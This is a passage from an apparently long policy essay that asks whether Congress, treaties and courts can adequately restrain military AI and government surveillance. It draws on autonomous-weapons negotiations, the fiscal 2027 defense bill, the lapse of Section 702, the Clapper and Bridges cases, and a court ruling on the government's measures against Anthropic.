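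- **People as targets.** The draft did not prohibit weapons that a person's presence triggers or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender.
- **Objects that are only sometimes military.** Earlier drafts had limited autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, radars and warships. Negotiators had taken the limit out. With it, the officer in the valley could not have sent her drone after the bus.

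The ICRC would add limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate, over what area and how many times it may strike. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require that a person can supervise them and switch them off. Its proposed ban on targeting people would still allow a weapon to destroy a tank, even if that kills the crew. But it would rule out a gun that fires by itself on infantry storming a base at night, and a government with soldiers on that base might reasonably object.

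One of the ICRC's reasons for the ban is that if armies develop autonomous weapons that target people, police forces may acquire them too. The law of war mostly does not apply to policing, but human rights law does. It allows lethal force only as a last resort, and matching a person to a target profile can hardly show that no other option remains.

Landmines are the best precedent for the treaty's supporters, because states found that general rules were not enough to govern them. A mine is a crude autonomous weapon, since it goes off when somebody steps on it, without a human making the decision. Distinction and proportionality always applied to mines, but states still added special rules in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996, and most agreed to a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. States also banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle.

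The precedent is weaker for autonomous drones because an inspector can recognise a mine, while an autonomous drone may differ from a semi-autonomous one only in a software setting. A government could sign a treaty and change the setting when war came, which might put an honest state at a disadvantage. This seems a stronger objection than the claim that existing law suffices, though it applies most to a ban that depends on the setting. Violating a limit on where a drone may be used, or against what, would leave more evidence on the ground.

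The proposed treaty would also leave a gap. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), an earlier draft from the Convention's expert group, described an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" by itself. Software that proposes targets to an officer falls outside that description, and the ICRC also leaves it out of its legal analysis. Claude reportedly did this work in the Iran campaign, so the treaty might not cover the military use of language models that matters most at present.

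### The votes and the talks

Large majorities in the General Assembly support action on autonomous weapons. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed a resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and another in 2024 by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. India voted against the first. The United States voted for both while opposing a treaty, so a yes vote did not commit a state to supporting one. In November 2025 the committee passed a third resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes the resolution's request that states complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation". This time the United States and Israel voted no, along with Russia.

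Assembly resolutions don't bind states. The drafting took place under the Convention, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block any decision. In 2023 the parties told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. By July 2026 the group had a draft that prohibited using these weapons where nobody could anticipate and limit their effects. It also required realistic testing, as well as human judgement and control, with specific measures for exercising them.

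The group adopted its final report on 4 September. The agreed text still contained a definition, a requirement of human control and provisions on accountability, and the group's Dutch chair called it "a monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating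 a protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the text referred to a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the text included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

The parties agreed instead that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The change of verb probably matters less than the delegates' struggle over it suggests, since elaborating a text together means negotiating it. Losing the prohibitions and the commitment to a binding protocol matters more. The conference's Swiss president defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", given that the need for consensus ruled out anything stronger. The ICRC regretted the outcome.

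The result weakens one part of the claim that existing law is sufficient, namely that somebody can correct the law if it proves inadequate. Under the Convention, governments that think the law is adequate can stop all the others from correcting it.

Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the Convention, and Løvold thinks they now must. States wrote the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty that way, without the consent of the United States, Russia, India or Israel, which have joined neither. The ICRC credits the landmine treaty with a vast fall in the number of victims, even though major military powers stayed out. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined, so it would not directly restrain the Pentagon. But it could still protect many people, because armed drones are now cheap enough for small armies to buy.

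## Whether Congress can keep the rules up to date

Congress can restrain the Pentagon by passing a statute. It doesn't need a treaty, which would bind the Pentagon only if the president ratified it with the Senate's consent. The government's argument depends on lawmakers using statutes to correct the law in reasonable time.

Congress had an unusually good chance to update the rules in 2026. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic had put AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in the news, and Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* reported that members of both parties objected to how the administration had treated the company. Congress also faced deadlines that year for the annual defense authorization bill and the renewal of Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies.

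### The powers Congress has

To change the law, both chambers must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Limits on the executive are harder to pass than most laws, since the person who signs the bill also runs the agencies it would restrict. A president who prefers the current rules can block changes to them with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

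Congress can also refuse to fund a programme. In 2002 newspapers revealed that the Pentagon's research agency was developing Total Information Awareness, a system for searching Americans' purchases, travel and other records for signs of terrorism. This was roughly the kind of surveillance that worries Amodei. Congress restricted the programme in February 2003 and ended its funding that September, within a year of the first reports. But a classified annex allowed some of the tools to be kept for use against foreigners, and journalists later reported that the NSA had taken over parts of the research.

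Hearings and compulsory reports show Congress what it may want to restrain. Wyden got the FBI's director to acknowledge buying Americans' data by asking him at a hearing. But they don't restrain anyone by themselves, because a committee that learns something worrying still has to get both chambers to pass a law or cut a budget.

### Slotkin's bill and its exception

At another hearing in 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told the Pentagon, "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law." She blamed Congress, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. She exaggerated, because Directive 3000.09 is a guideline and the Fourth Amendment is law. But hardly any statute deals specifically with the two uses Anthropic wanted to rule out.

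In March she introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also has a clause on each of Anthropic's two subjects, AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The surveillance clause would prohibit using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the country without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from, including data the Department bought. The Department could still buy a file of phone locations for all of Denver, but it could not use a model to work out where one nurse goes without a legal basis specific to her. The clause would also protect foreign students and other visitors, whom OpenAI's contract leaves out. It comes close to addressing Amodei's main worry about surveillance.

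The bill has some weak points. It doesn't define an "articulable legal basis", which is probably a much lower standard than probable cause, and no judge would have to agree that one existed. A separate ban on monitoring activities such as worship and protest applies only if monitoring them is the Defense Department's sole purpose, and officials can usually name a second one. The bill also covers only that department, so it wouldn't restrict the FBI or ICE.

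The weapons clause would change less. It would forbid lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which mostly puts the directive's undefined phrase into a statute. Other uses of AI in such weapons would have to comply with the directive as it stood on 25 January 2023. Hegseth could no longer loosen the rules by rewriting the directive. But the statute would also preserve the directive's faults, including its unclear treatment of targeting software that runs on a server.

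The bill has an emergency exception for weapons but none for surveillance or nuclear launch. The secretary could waive the weapons clause for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. He would have to sign it himself and certify to the defense committees that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the weapon was no more likely to depart from its commander's intent than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. He would also have to notify Congress within five days, in an unclassified document that could include a classified annex.

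Slotkin's exception is stricter than the directive's waiver for "urgent military need", because it requires evidence comparing the weapon with human operators. If trained gunners hit the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error to be 95 percent confident that the weapon was no worse. They would also need a documented error rate for the gunners, which may not exist for many combat tasks. A secretary in a hurry might certify the comparison on little evidence. Congress would find out only afterwards, and it would need a new law or a budget cut to stop the secretary.

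The Pentagon replied that it already complies with the limits Slotkin proposed. If so, the bill would cost it very little.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Several other senators wrote bills. Adam Schiff of California began drafting one in March to set legal limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York announced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act on 2 June, with no co-sponsors, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Her bill would also have kept AI out of the targeting of nuclear weapons. Mark Kelly of Arizona worked with a House member on a proposal to keep people in charge of lethal force.

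None of these bills has become law on its own, and their sponsors mostly didn't expect that. They wanted to put their limits into the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy bill that Congress has passed every year since 1961. A president who would veto a short bill on AI is much less likely to veto the entire defense bill over a few clauses.

The plan worked in the Senate Armed Services Committee. On 10 June it finished a draft that mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and takes in large parts of Kelly's. The Arms Control Association describes what the draft would require of autonomous weapons and military AI:

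- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Department must maintain a central record of failures and near misses.
- The senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 would become a matter of statute, so a secretary could no longer abolish them.

The records of target selection could matter most for language models. If an officer approves 300 proposed targets in an hour and one is a school, investigators could use the records to see why the software proposed it. The draft gives much of the testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but the Pentagon's latest request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

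Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association finds the draft's surveillance protections less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. This could matter because OpenAI's contract shows how much surveillance a loosely worded ban can still allow.

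The committee's vote is the best evidence from 2026 for the government's premise. The Republican majority accepted limits on a Republican administration three months after that administration had punished a company for requesting similar ones. Slotkin had told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* that she expected her text to be in the draft from the start, which she took as a sign of agreement between the parties. The draft also supports military AI, urging the Department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, thought the proposals before Congress still left important gaps in civilian protection.

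The House committee's version would instead have required the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but it largely left the answers to the Pentagon. The committee approved this on 5 June, the same day Trump ordered Hegseth to rewrite the directive, so the provision would have added little. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had got only as far as the committee.

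Negotiators then had to merge the two versions. The House Armed Services Committee released a final text of 4,110 pages on 8 December, while the House and Senate still disagreed about what else to pass with it, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Any of the Senate's limits that remain in the text will not be binding until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

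### The bill on purchased data

Slotkin's bill would restrict what the Department does with purchased data. An older proposal, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying from data brokers the kinds of records that they need a court order to get from a phone or internet company. Under this rule, an agency that wanted the nurse's movements could no longer buy them instead of asking a judge.

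Wyden and other senators from both parties first introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2021. The House passed a version in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it, and it died when that Congress ended. In November 2026 more than 25 civil society groups were still asking Congress to close the gap, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* recounts.

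Congress's record on government data purchases is evidence against this premise. Congress has known about the purchases for years, and one chamber has passed a bill to stop them, but nothing has changed. Opponents' reasons included the loss of useful intelligence and foreign governments' continued ability to buy the same data, but most opponents never had to defend those reasons in a Senate vote.

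### What happened to Section 702

Congress has attached an expiry date to Section 702 since it created the programme in 2008. The 2024 renewal lasted two years, and a short extension then moved the deadline to 12 June 2026.

On 5 June seven Republicans joined Democrats in the Senate to block a bipartisan deal to extend the FISA surveillance program (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension, and its members left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The law's repeal provision took effect the next day.

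Some Republicans voted no because they wanted changes to the programme. Many Democrats turned against renewal when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal ally who regulated mortgages, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill he couldn't pass. So the lapse was not really a decision about privacy, and Congress never settled the main question in dispute, whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans.

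The lapse also had little immediate effect, because existing court orders let collection continue, probably until 17 March 2027. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that after that, the government would generally need a separate order, based on probable cause, for each foreign target it wanted to monitor through an American company. The government had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, so most of the programme would have to stop.

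Before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, asking that officials draft an executive order, "if necessary", to authorise surveillance in place of the law. Their worry about losing track of foreign threats was reasonable, but two of the legislators best placed to fix the statute were suggesting that the president fill the gap alone. An executive order also can't do some things a statute can, such as compel a phone company to hand over messages.

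In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay put lives at risk. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. The senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to renew it before the new Congress met in January, when their party would take control of both chambers. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to do this through the defense bill, although the new majority would probably have reformed the programme. Negotiators had not decided by 18 November. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform.

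The groups that wrote to Congress in November called it "a serious procedural and substantive failure" to add the renewal to the defense bill without proper debate and a vote. Their objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the limits on military AI, which also depend on the defense bill to avoid a separate vote. Because Congress must pass that bill, it can be used to enact new restrictions or to renew a power without reforming it.

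The 2024 renewal reflects better on Congress. In a fact sheet, Himes's committee staff credit it with more than 50 reforms (House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 2026). FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. They rose to 7,413 in 2025, an increase of about a third that the intelligence agencies described as slight. Congress was not responsible for all of the fall, because the FBI had adopted the stricter approval procedures before Congress made them law. Making them law was still useful, because a later director can't quietly drop them.

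Congress kept returning to Section 702 because the law has an expiry date. Officials who want to keep the power must argue for it before it ends. Agencies' purchases of data have no such deadline, so they continue unless objectors persuade Congress to act. Congress similarly ended the bulk collection of phone records in June 2015, when the law behind it was expiring. Snowden had exposed the collection in June 2013.

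### Slow laws and fast models

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thought even the new interest in regulating AI was at least a year behind the technology.

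The bill on purchased data illustrates his point. When senators introduced it in April 2021, no model could have read a million people's location records and worked out who they were. According to Amodei, models could barely write a coherent line of code as late as 2022, and by 2026 they were writing most of the code at major AI companies. In Wen and Li's tests, the share of interview subjects that a model could name more than doubled between models released in April 2025 and July 2026. The bill is still not law more than five years later, and the data purchases it was meant to stop now reveal far more about people.

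One reply from defenders of the present system is that delay can be deliberate. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that policy often moves slowly "for good reasons", because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. The Senate's refusal to renew Section 702 without changes was a delay of this kind, at least for the Republicans who wanted reforms.

Another reply is that inaction by Congress is also a democratic result. Voters elected the members who did not restrict the purchases, and nobody is entitled to a law merely because they feel strongly about it. This is true, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks a company should step in whenever Congress does not. But inaction is poor evidence that Congress thinks the law is adequate. Slotkin described the lack of rules as a failure. Members may have disagreed about the remedy, or a few leaders may have kept the bill off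 the calendar.

Congress has also acted quickly before. In August 2007 it passed the Protect America Act, the forerunner of Section 702, within five days of its introduction. However, that law expanded surveillance, and the administration had asked for it. Congress took two years to end the bulk collection of phone records. It can also impose limits quickly, as it did when it ended Total Information Awareness, but in that case it knew about the programme before it was running. An agency can use AI to analyse purchased data without starting a new programme that might attract Congress's attention, because it needs only a contract for a general-purpose model and a file it already has.

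A stronger reply is that early rules can be wrong. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) notes that the 1978 surveillance act depended on the technology of its time. By 2008 many foreign targets were using American internet companies, and Congress had to rewrite the act to cover them. Amodei has seen the problem in his own company's safety policy, and writes that a rigid list of requirements can direct 95 percent of the effort to things that hardly matter while missing some of the biggest risks. He adds that a company can revise its policy much more easily than Congress can revise a statute.

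This is a good reason to be careful with technical rules, such as a required error rate or a definition of an autonomous weapon. Slotkin's bill is risky because it would write the 2023 directive into law just as targeting moves into software that the directive barely covers. The same concern is a much weaker reason to delay rules on purchased data. A rule requiring an agency to get a warrant for a month of someone's movements, whether it demands the records or buys them, would have been as clear in 2021 as it is now. Amodei himself says that this gap "predates AI". Fast models did not cause Congress's inaction, though they have made it more harmful.

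### Asking Congress first

The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, has proposed requiring Congress's approval for major government AI deployments. This resembles the Senate's advice and consent role, in which a president chooses a defense secretary but the nominee can't take office permanently until senators agree. If the Department wanted to use a model to analyse Americans' location records in bulk, it would have to ask Congress, and it couldn't go ahead if Congress did nothing. Expiry dates work similarly for existing powers, which lapse unless Congress renews them.

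This would help the law keep pace with technology better than any list of banned uses, because Congress wouldn't have to foresee each use. It would also strengthen officials' claim that elected government should set the limits, and officials who make that claim would have little reason to object to putting the question to elected legislators.

If Congress had to approve every "major" deployment, it would have to define the term, and an agency could divide a large system into small ones to stay below the threshold. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, and Congress can't seriously debate each one. It would do better to approve a purpose, such as proposing targets in a named campaign, and let the Department change models without new approval unless the purpose changed. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1983 that Congress can't give one chamber a veto over executive decisions.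 Congress could comply by prohibiting a kind of deployment until an ordinary statute permits it.

A weaker version would let a deployment go ahead unless Congress objected, as with foreign arms sales. The president notifies Congress of a sale, and Congress can block it by passing a resolution, which the president may veto. By 2025, Congress had never blocked a sale this way. Such a procedure would keep Congress informed but probably give it very little control.

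Congress may not even get the information it needs to update the rules. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing AI models, which a June executive order had called for. The framework concerns access to companies' models before release, not surveillance or weapons as such, and parts of it may need to stay secret. But legislators who want to know how reliable a model is before the military depends on it would start with those tests. Congressional committees, which Democrats will chair from January, can subpoena documents that the administration won't volunteer.

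## What courts can review

Courts can stop an illegal programme without waiting for Congress to pass a law. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* are the rulings that did most to limit phone tracking. But a federal judge can't open an investigation, so somebody has to bring a case, show that the government harmed them, and prove what it did. The defendants in both cases could do this because prosecutors had used the phone records against them. This is much harder for people whom an agency watches but never charges.

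### Proving that the government watched you

Anyone who sues in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly to secret surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged Section 702 on the day it became law in 2008. They often spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to target, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person rather than by phone.

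The Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. Justice Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that these plaintiffs relied on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, get the FISA court's approval and succeed in intercepting something, and the plaintiffs would have to be part of the intercepted conversation. The flights didn't count as an injury, because people can't create standing by spending money to guard against a harm they only fear. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the interceptions very likely. One of the lawyers had represented a man from whom the government had already intercepted about 10,000 telephone calls and 20,000 emails.

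Alito denied that this put Section 702 beyond review. Prosecutors who use information from the programme must tell the defendant, who can then challenge it, and the government's lawyers had assured the Court that prosecutors were doing this. But prosecutors began telling defendants only in October 2013.

Agron Hasbajrami, whose appeal led to the 2019 ruling on searches of stored emails, learned of the surveillance from such a notice. Agents had arrested him in 2011, and he had pleaded guilty by the time he got it. In December 2024, thirteen years after the arrest, a trial judge held that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching the stored messages for his, but she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

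The nurse in Denver would probably never get that far, because if an agency buys a file of phone locations and never charges her, nobody has to tell her that she is in it. FISA's duty to notify defendants doesn't cover purchased data, so a prosecution might not reveal the purchase either.

Requiring standing makes sense because without it, anyone could sue over any policy they disliked, and unelected judges would end up supervising the whole government. But the rule works poorly for surveillance, because the better an agency keeps its secrets, the less evidence plaintiffs can show a judge.

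### State secrets

Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The court dismisses the case if it can't go on fairly without that evidence.

The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began when an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, claiming that it would reveal secret equipment. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described an engine fire and poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment.

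Secrecy can end a lawsuit even when the plaintiff has evidence of standing. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 for copying and searching internet traffic as it crossed the country's main cables. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit concluded that Wikimedia had enough evidence of interception to justify a trial on standing, but dismissed the case under the state secrets privilege because the NSA couldn't defend itself without disclosing how the programme worked. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. It had ruled in 2022, in a case about an FBI informant in California mosques, that FISA's procedure for handling secret evidence does not displace the privilege.

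The government needs some protection of this kind. If a lawsuit could force the NSA to confirm whom it monitors, a foreign spy could sue to find out whether he was being monitored. Judges could reduce the harm from this protection by reading the secret evidence in private before accepting a claim of privilege, and they sometimes do. In *Reynolds*, briefly reviewing the accident report might have been enough to assess the government's claim.

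### Deference on national security

A plaintiff with standing and evidence may still lose because judges give extra weight to the executive's opinion on national security. The usual justification is that officials have expertise and access to intelligence that judges lack, and that a president, unlike a judge, can be punished by voters for a bad military decision.

Courts defer most to the government in cases about the use of force. In 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda and a policeman who was with him. Their family sued, but in 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to consider whether the strike was lawful, because that would have meant second-guessing a military decision that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this result, but she wrote separately to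 call congressional oversight "a joke" and ask who would check such decisions if judges did not.

A court is therefore very unlikely to decide whether a commander who released an autonomous drone exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment". A court-martial could try an officer for a crime, but only if the military chose to prosecute. So judges matter to the claim that existing law is sufficient mostly as a check on surveillance. Two past cases give some idea of how well that check works.

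### The phone records programme

Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the FISA court order a business to hand over records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From May 2006 the court used it to order phone companies to give the NSA records of an enormous number of Americans' calls. The records included the phone numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not the conversations. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant, even if almost every call in it was innocent, because analysts couldn't find a terrorist's unknown contacts without it.

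Analysts could start a search only from a phone number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. They could then look at that number's contacts, those people's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each person had 40 contacts, one suspect led to about 64,000 people at the third step.

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published one of the court's orders, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. It directed part of Verizon to hand over, every day, records of all its customers' calls. Two days later President Obama responded that Congress had repeatedly authorised the programme and that federal judges were overseeing it. He added that "we're going to have some problems here" if people didn't trust Congress and the judges any more than they trusted the executive branch.

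His description was largely accurate. More than a dozen FISA judges had together approved the collection more than thirty times, and Congress had twice renewed the law behind it. The judges had also supervised the program to some extent. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton learned that the NSA was comparing each day's calls with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard of suspicion. He wrote that the agency had "so frequently and systemically violated" the rules that this part of the system had never worked. For several months he made the NSA ask the court's permission for each search.

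But the violations had lasted more than two and a half years, and Walton learned of them because the government reported them. FISA judges heard only from the government's lawyers, and no FISA judge wrote a full opinion explaining why everybody's records were "relevant" until August 2013, after the leak. Congress also supervised the programme less closely than Obama suggested. Before the 2011 renewal, the House Intelligence Committee did not share a classified paper describing the programme with other members, so some voted without having had the chance to read it.

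The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued within days of the leak, less than four months after the Supreme Court rejected *Clapper*, in which it had represented the plaintiffs. This time the ACLU had standing because it was a Verizon customer and had a copy of the order. On 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit ruled that the programme exceeded the statute. The judges reasoned that the word "relevant" would limit nothing if it covered any records that might become useful one day. They also refused to assume that Congress had approved this reading by renewing the law, because the reading was secret and many members may not have known of it. They didn't decide whether the programme was constitutional.

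Another plaintiff, the lawyer Larry Klayman, persuaded a trial judge that the programme probably violated the Fourth Amendment. The appeals court in Washington threw out his injunction in August 2015. Klayman was a customer of Verizon Wireless, but the leaked order named Verizon Business Network Services, so even with the leaked order he had not shown that the NSA was likely to have his records.

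By then Congress had replaced the law with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2 June 2015, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get a court order for specific search terms. The Act also provided for outside lawyers to argue before the FISA court in important cases and required the government to publish or summarise the court's significant opinions. Bulk collection ended that November.

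A defender of the sufficiency claim can point out that an ordinary court found that existing law forbade the programme, less than two years after the public learned of it, and that an elected legislature wrote a better law. No phone company had to refuse to cooperate for this to happen. A critic can answer that the same institutions had approved the programme for seven years and changed course only after Snowden's leak, for which prosecutors charged him with crimes.

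The critic seems to have the stronger argument, since the claim is supposed to cover programmes that are secret today. The 2015 reforms do make a repeat less likely, because an outside lawyer could now challenge a theory like the one about relevance before a FISA judge accepted it. But the reforms don't help when an agency buys location data, because the purchase never goes before the FISA court.

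### Facial recognition in Cardiff

British police have used live facial recognition openly, so their use of it tests the claim without the problem of secrecy. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares them with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. The software alerts an officer to any likely match and deletes everyone else's data almost immediately.

South Wales Police began using a live facial recognition system in 2017. At a football final in Cardiff that June, 2,297 of its 2,470 alerts were wrong. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed the cameras had scanned him twice, once while he was shopping in December and once at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. He sued with support from the campaign group Liberty.

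No act of Parliament dealt specifically with police facial recognition. The force and the Home Office argued that none was needed, because officers already had a common-law power to prevent crime and had to obey data protection, equality and human rights law, a code of practice on cameras and the force's own policies. In 2019 the High Court agreed that this framework was adequate.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", which requires rules clear enough to prevent officers from acting arbitrarily. The judges found that the policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. One permitted category, people about whom the police wanted intelligence, could include almost anyone. The force had also not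 adequately assessed the effects on privacy, and had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had kept the software's training data confidential.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the effect on him was slight, and that the cameras' scanning of many other people did not make it weightier. They said that weighing the effect was "not a question of simple multiplication". A senior court thus accepted an argument that defenders of bulk data analysis also make.

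The judges didn't require a new statute because they thought better local policies could supply the missing rules. The force wrote new policies and resumed scanning. The College of Policing, which sets standards for officers in England and Wales, issued national guidance in 2022.

Police use of facial recognition has since grown greatly. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts. That is a far better record than Cardiff's in 2017, although the count excludes wanted people the system missed. The national equality regulator nevertheless said in August 2025 that the Metropolitan Police's policy was incompatible with human rights law. In January 2026 the High Court heard a challenge to the policy from Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a youth worker officers had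 stopped after a false match.

The government has also partly changed its position. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated law for facial recognition. It maintained that the police could already use the technology lawfully, but accepted that rules spread across several statutes and policies did not give the police or the public enough confidence. A month later, without waiting for the new law, it announced plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

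*Bridges* supports the sufficiency claim because old, general laws were enough to stop a careless use of a new technology. It also counts against the claim, because the Home Office had assured everyone that the framework was adequate, a court had accepted this, and the police had been scanning crowds for three years before anyone with authority disagreed. The police then wrote most of the replacement rules themselves. On balance, the case shows that courts can correct surveillance they know about, but slowly.

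The force did not contest Bridges's right to sue, even though nobody could confirm that the cameras had captured his face. In an American court, that lack of evidence could have ended his case under *Clapper*.

### Judge Lin's judgment

The president and the defense secretary announced their measures against Anthropic on social media, and the company stood to lose contracts, so it could easily show that it had grounds to sue. The government also gave its reasons in a memorandum that the judges could read. The company's two lawsuits were therefore largely about how much the courts should defer to the government.

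Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco on 27 August 2026. The case covered Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's announcement that contractors must stop doing business with Anthropic, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a national security system.

Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, first found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In a retaliation case, the plaintiff must show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Lin thought it had not come close to proving this. She called the record "slim", since the only rationale was Emil Michael's four-page memorandum, which came after two of the three measures.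 The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model. Their remaining argument was that Anthropic had lost the government's "trust", partly by being hostile in the press. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in sensitive settings, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

Her second finding was about due process. The Fifth Amendment generally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes away someone's liberty, which can include the freedom to run a business without an official label that ruins its reputation. Anthropic got no hearing beforehand, and the government hadn't shown that the matter was too urgent for one.

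Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, that the designation was arbitrary, and that the Department had made procedural errors, which it conceded. She found that Hegseth's ban on contractors had no basis in the statute. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against individual agencies. Lin set the designation aside and blocked the wider measures.

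None of this obliged the Department to use Claude. Lin wrote that the Department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It could have let the contract end because it disliked the terms, but it couldn't forbid a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, argued that Lin gave too little weight to what the Department needs from an essential supplier. But he agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

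### The ruling in Washington

The other designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may hear challenges under that statute, so Anthropic needed two lawsuits.

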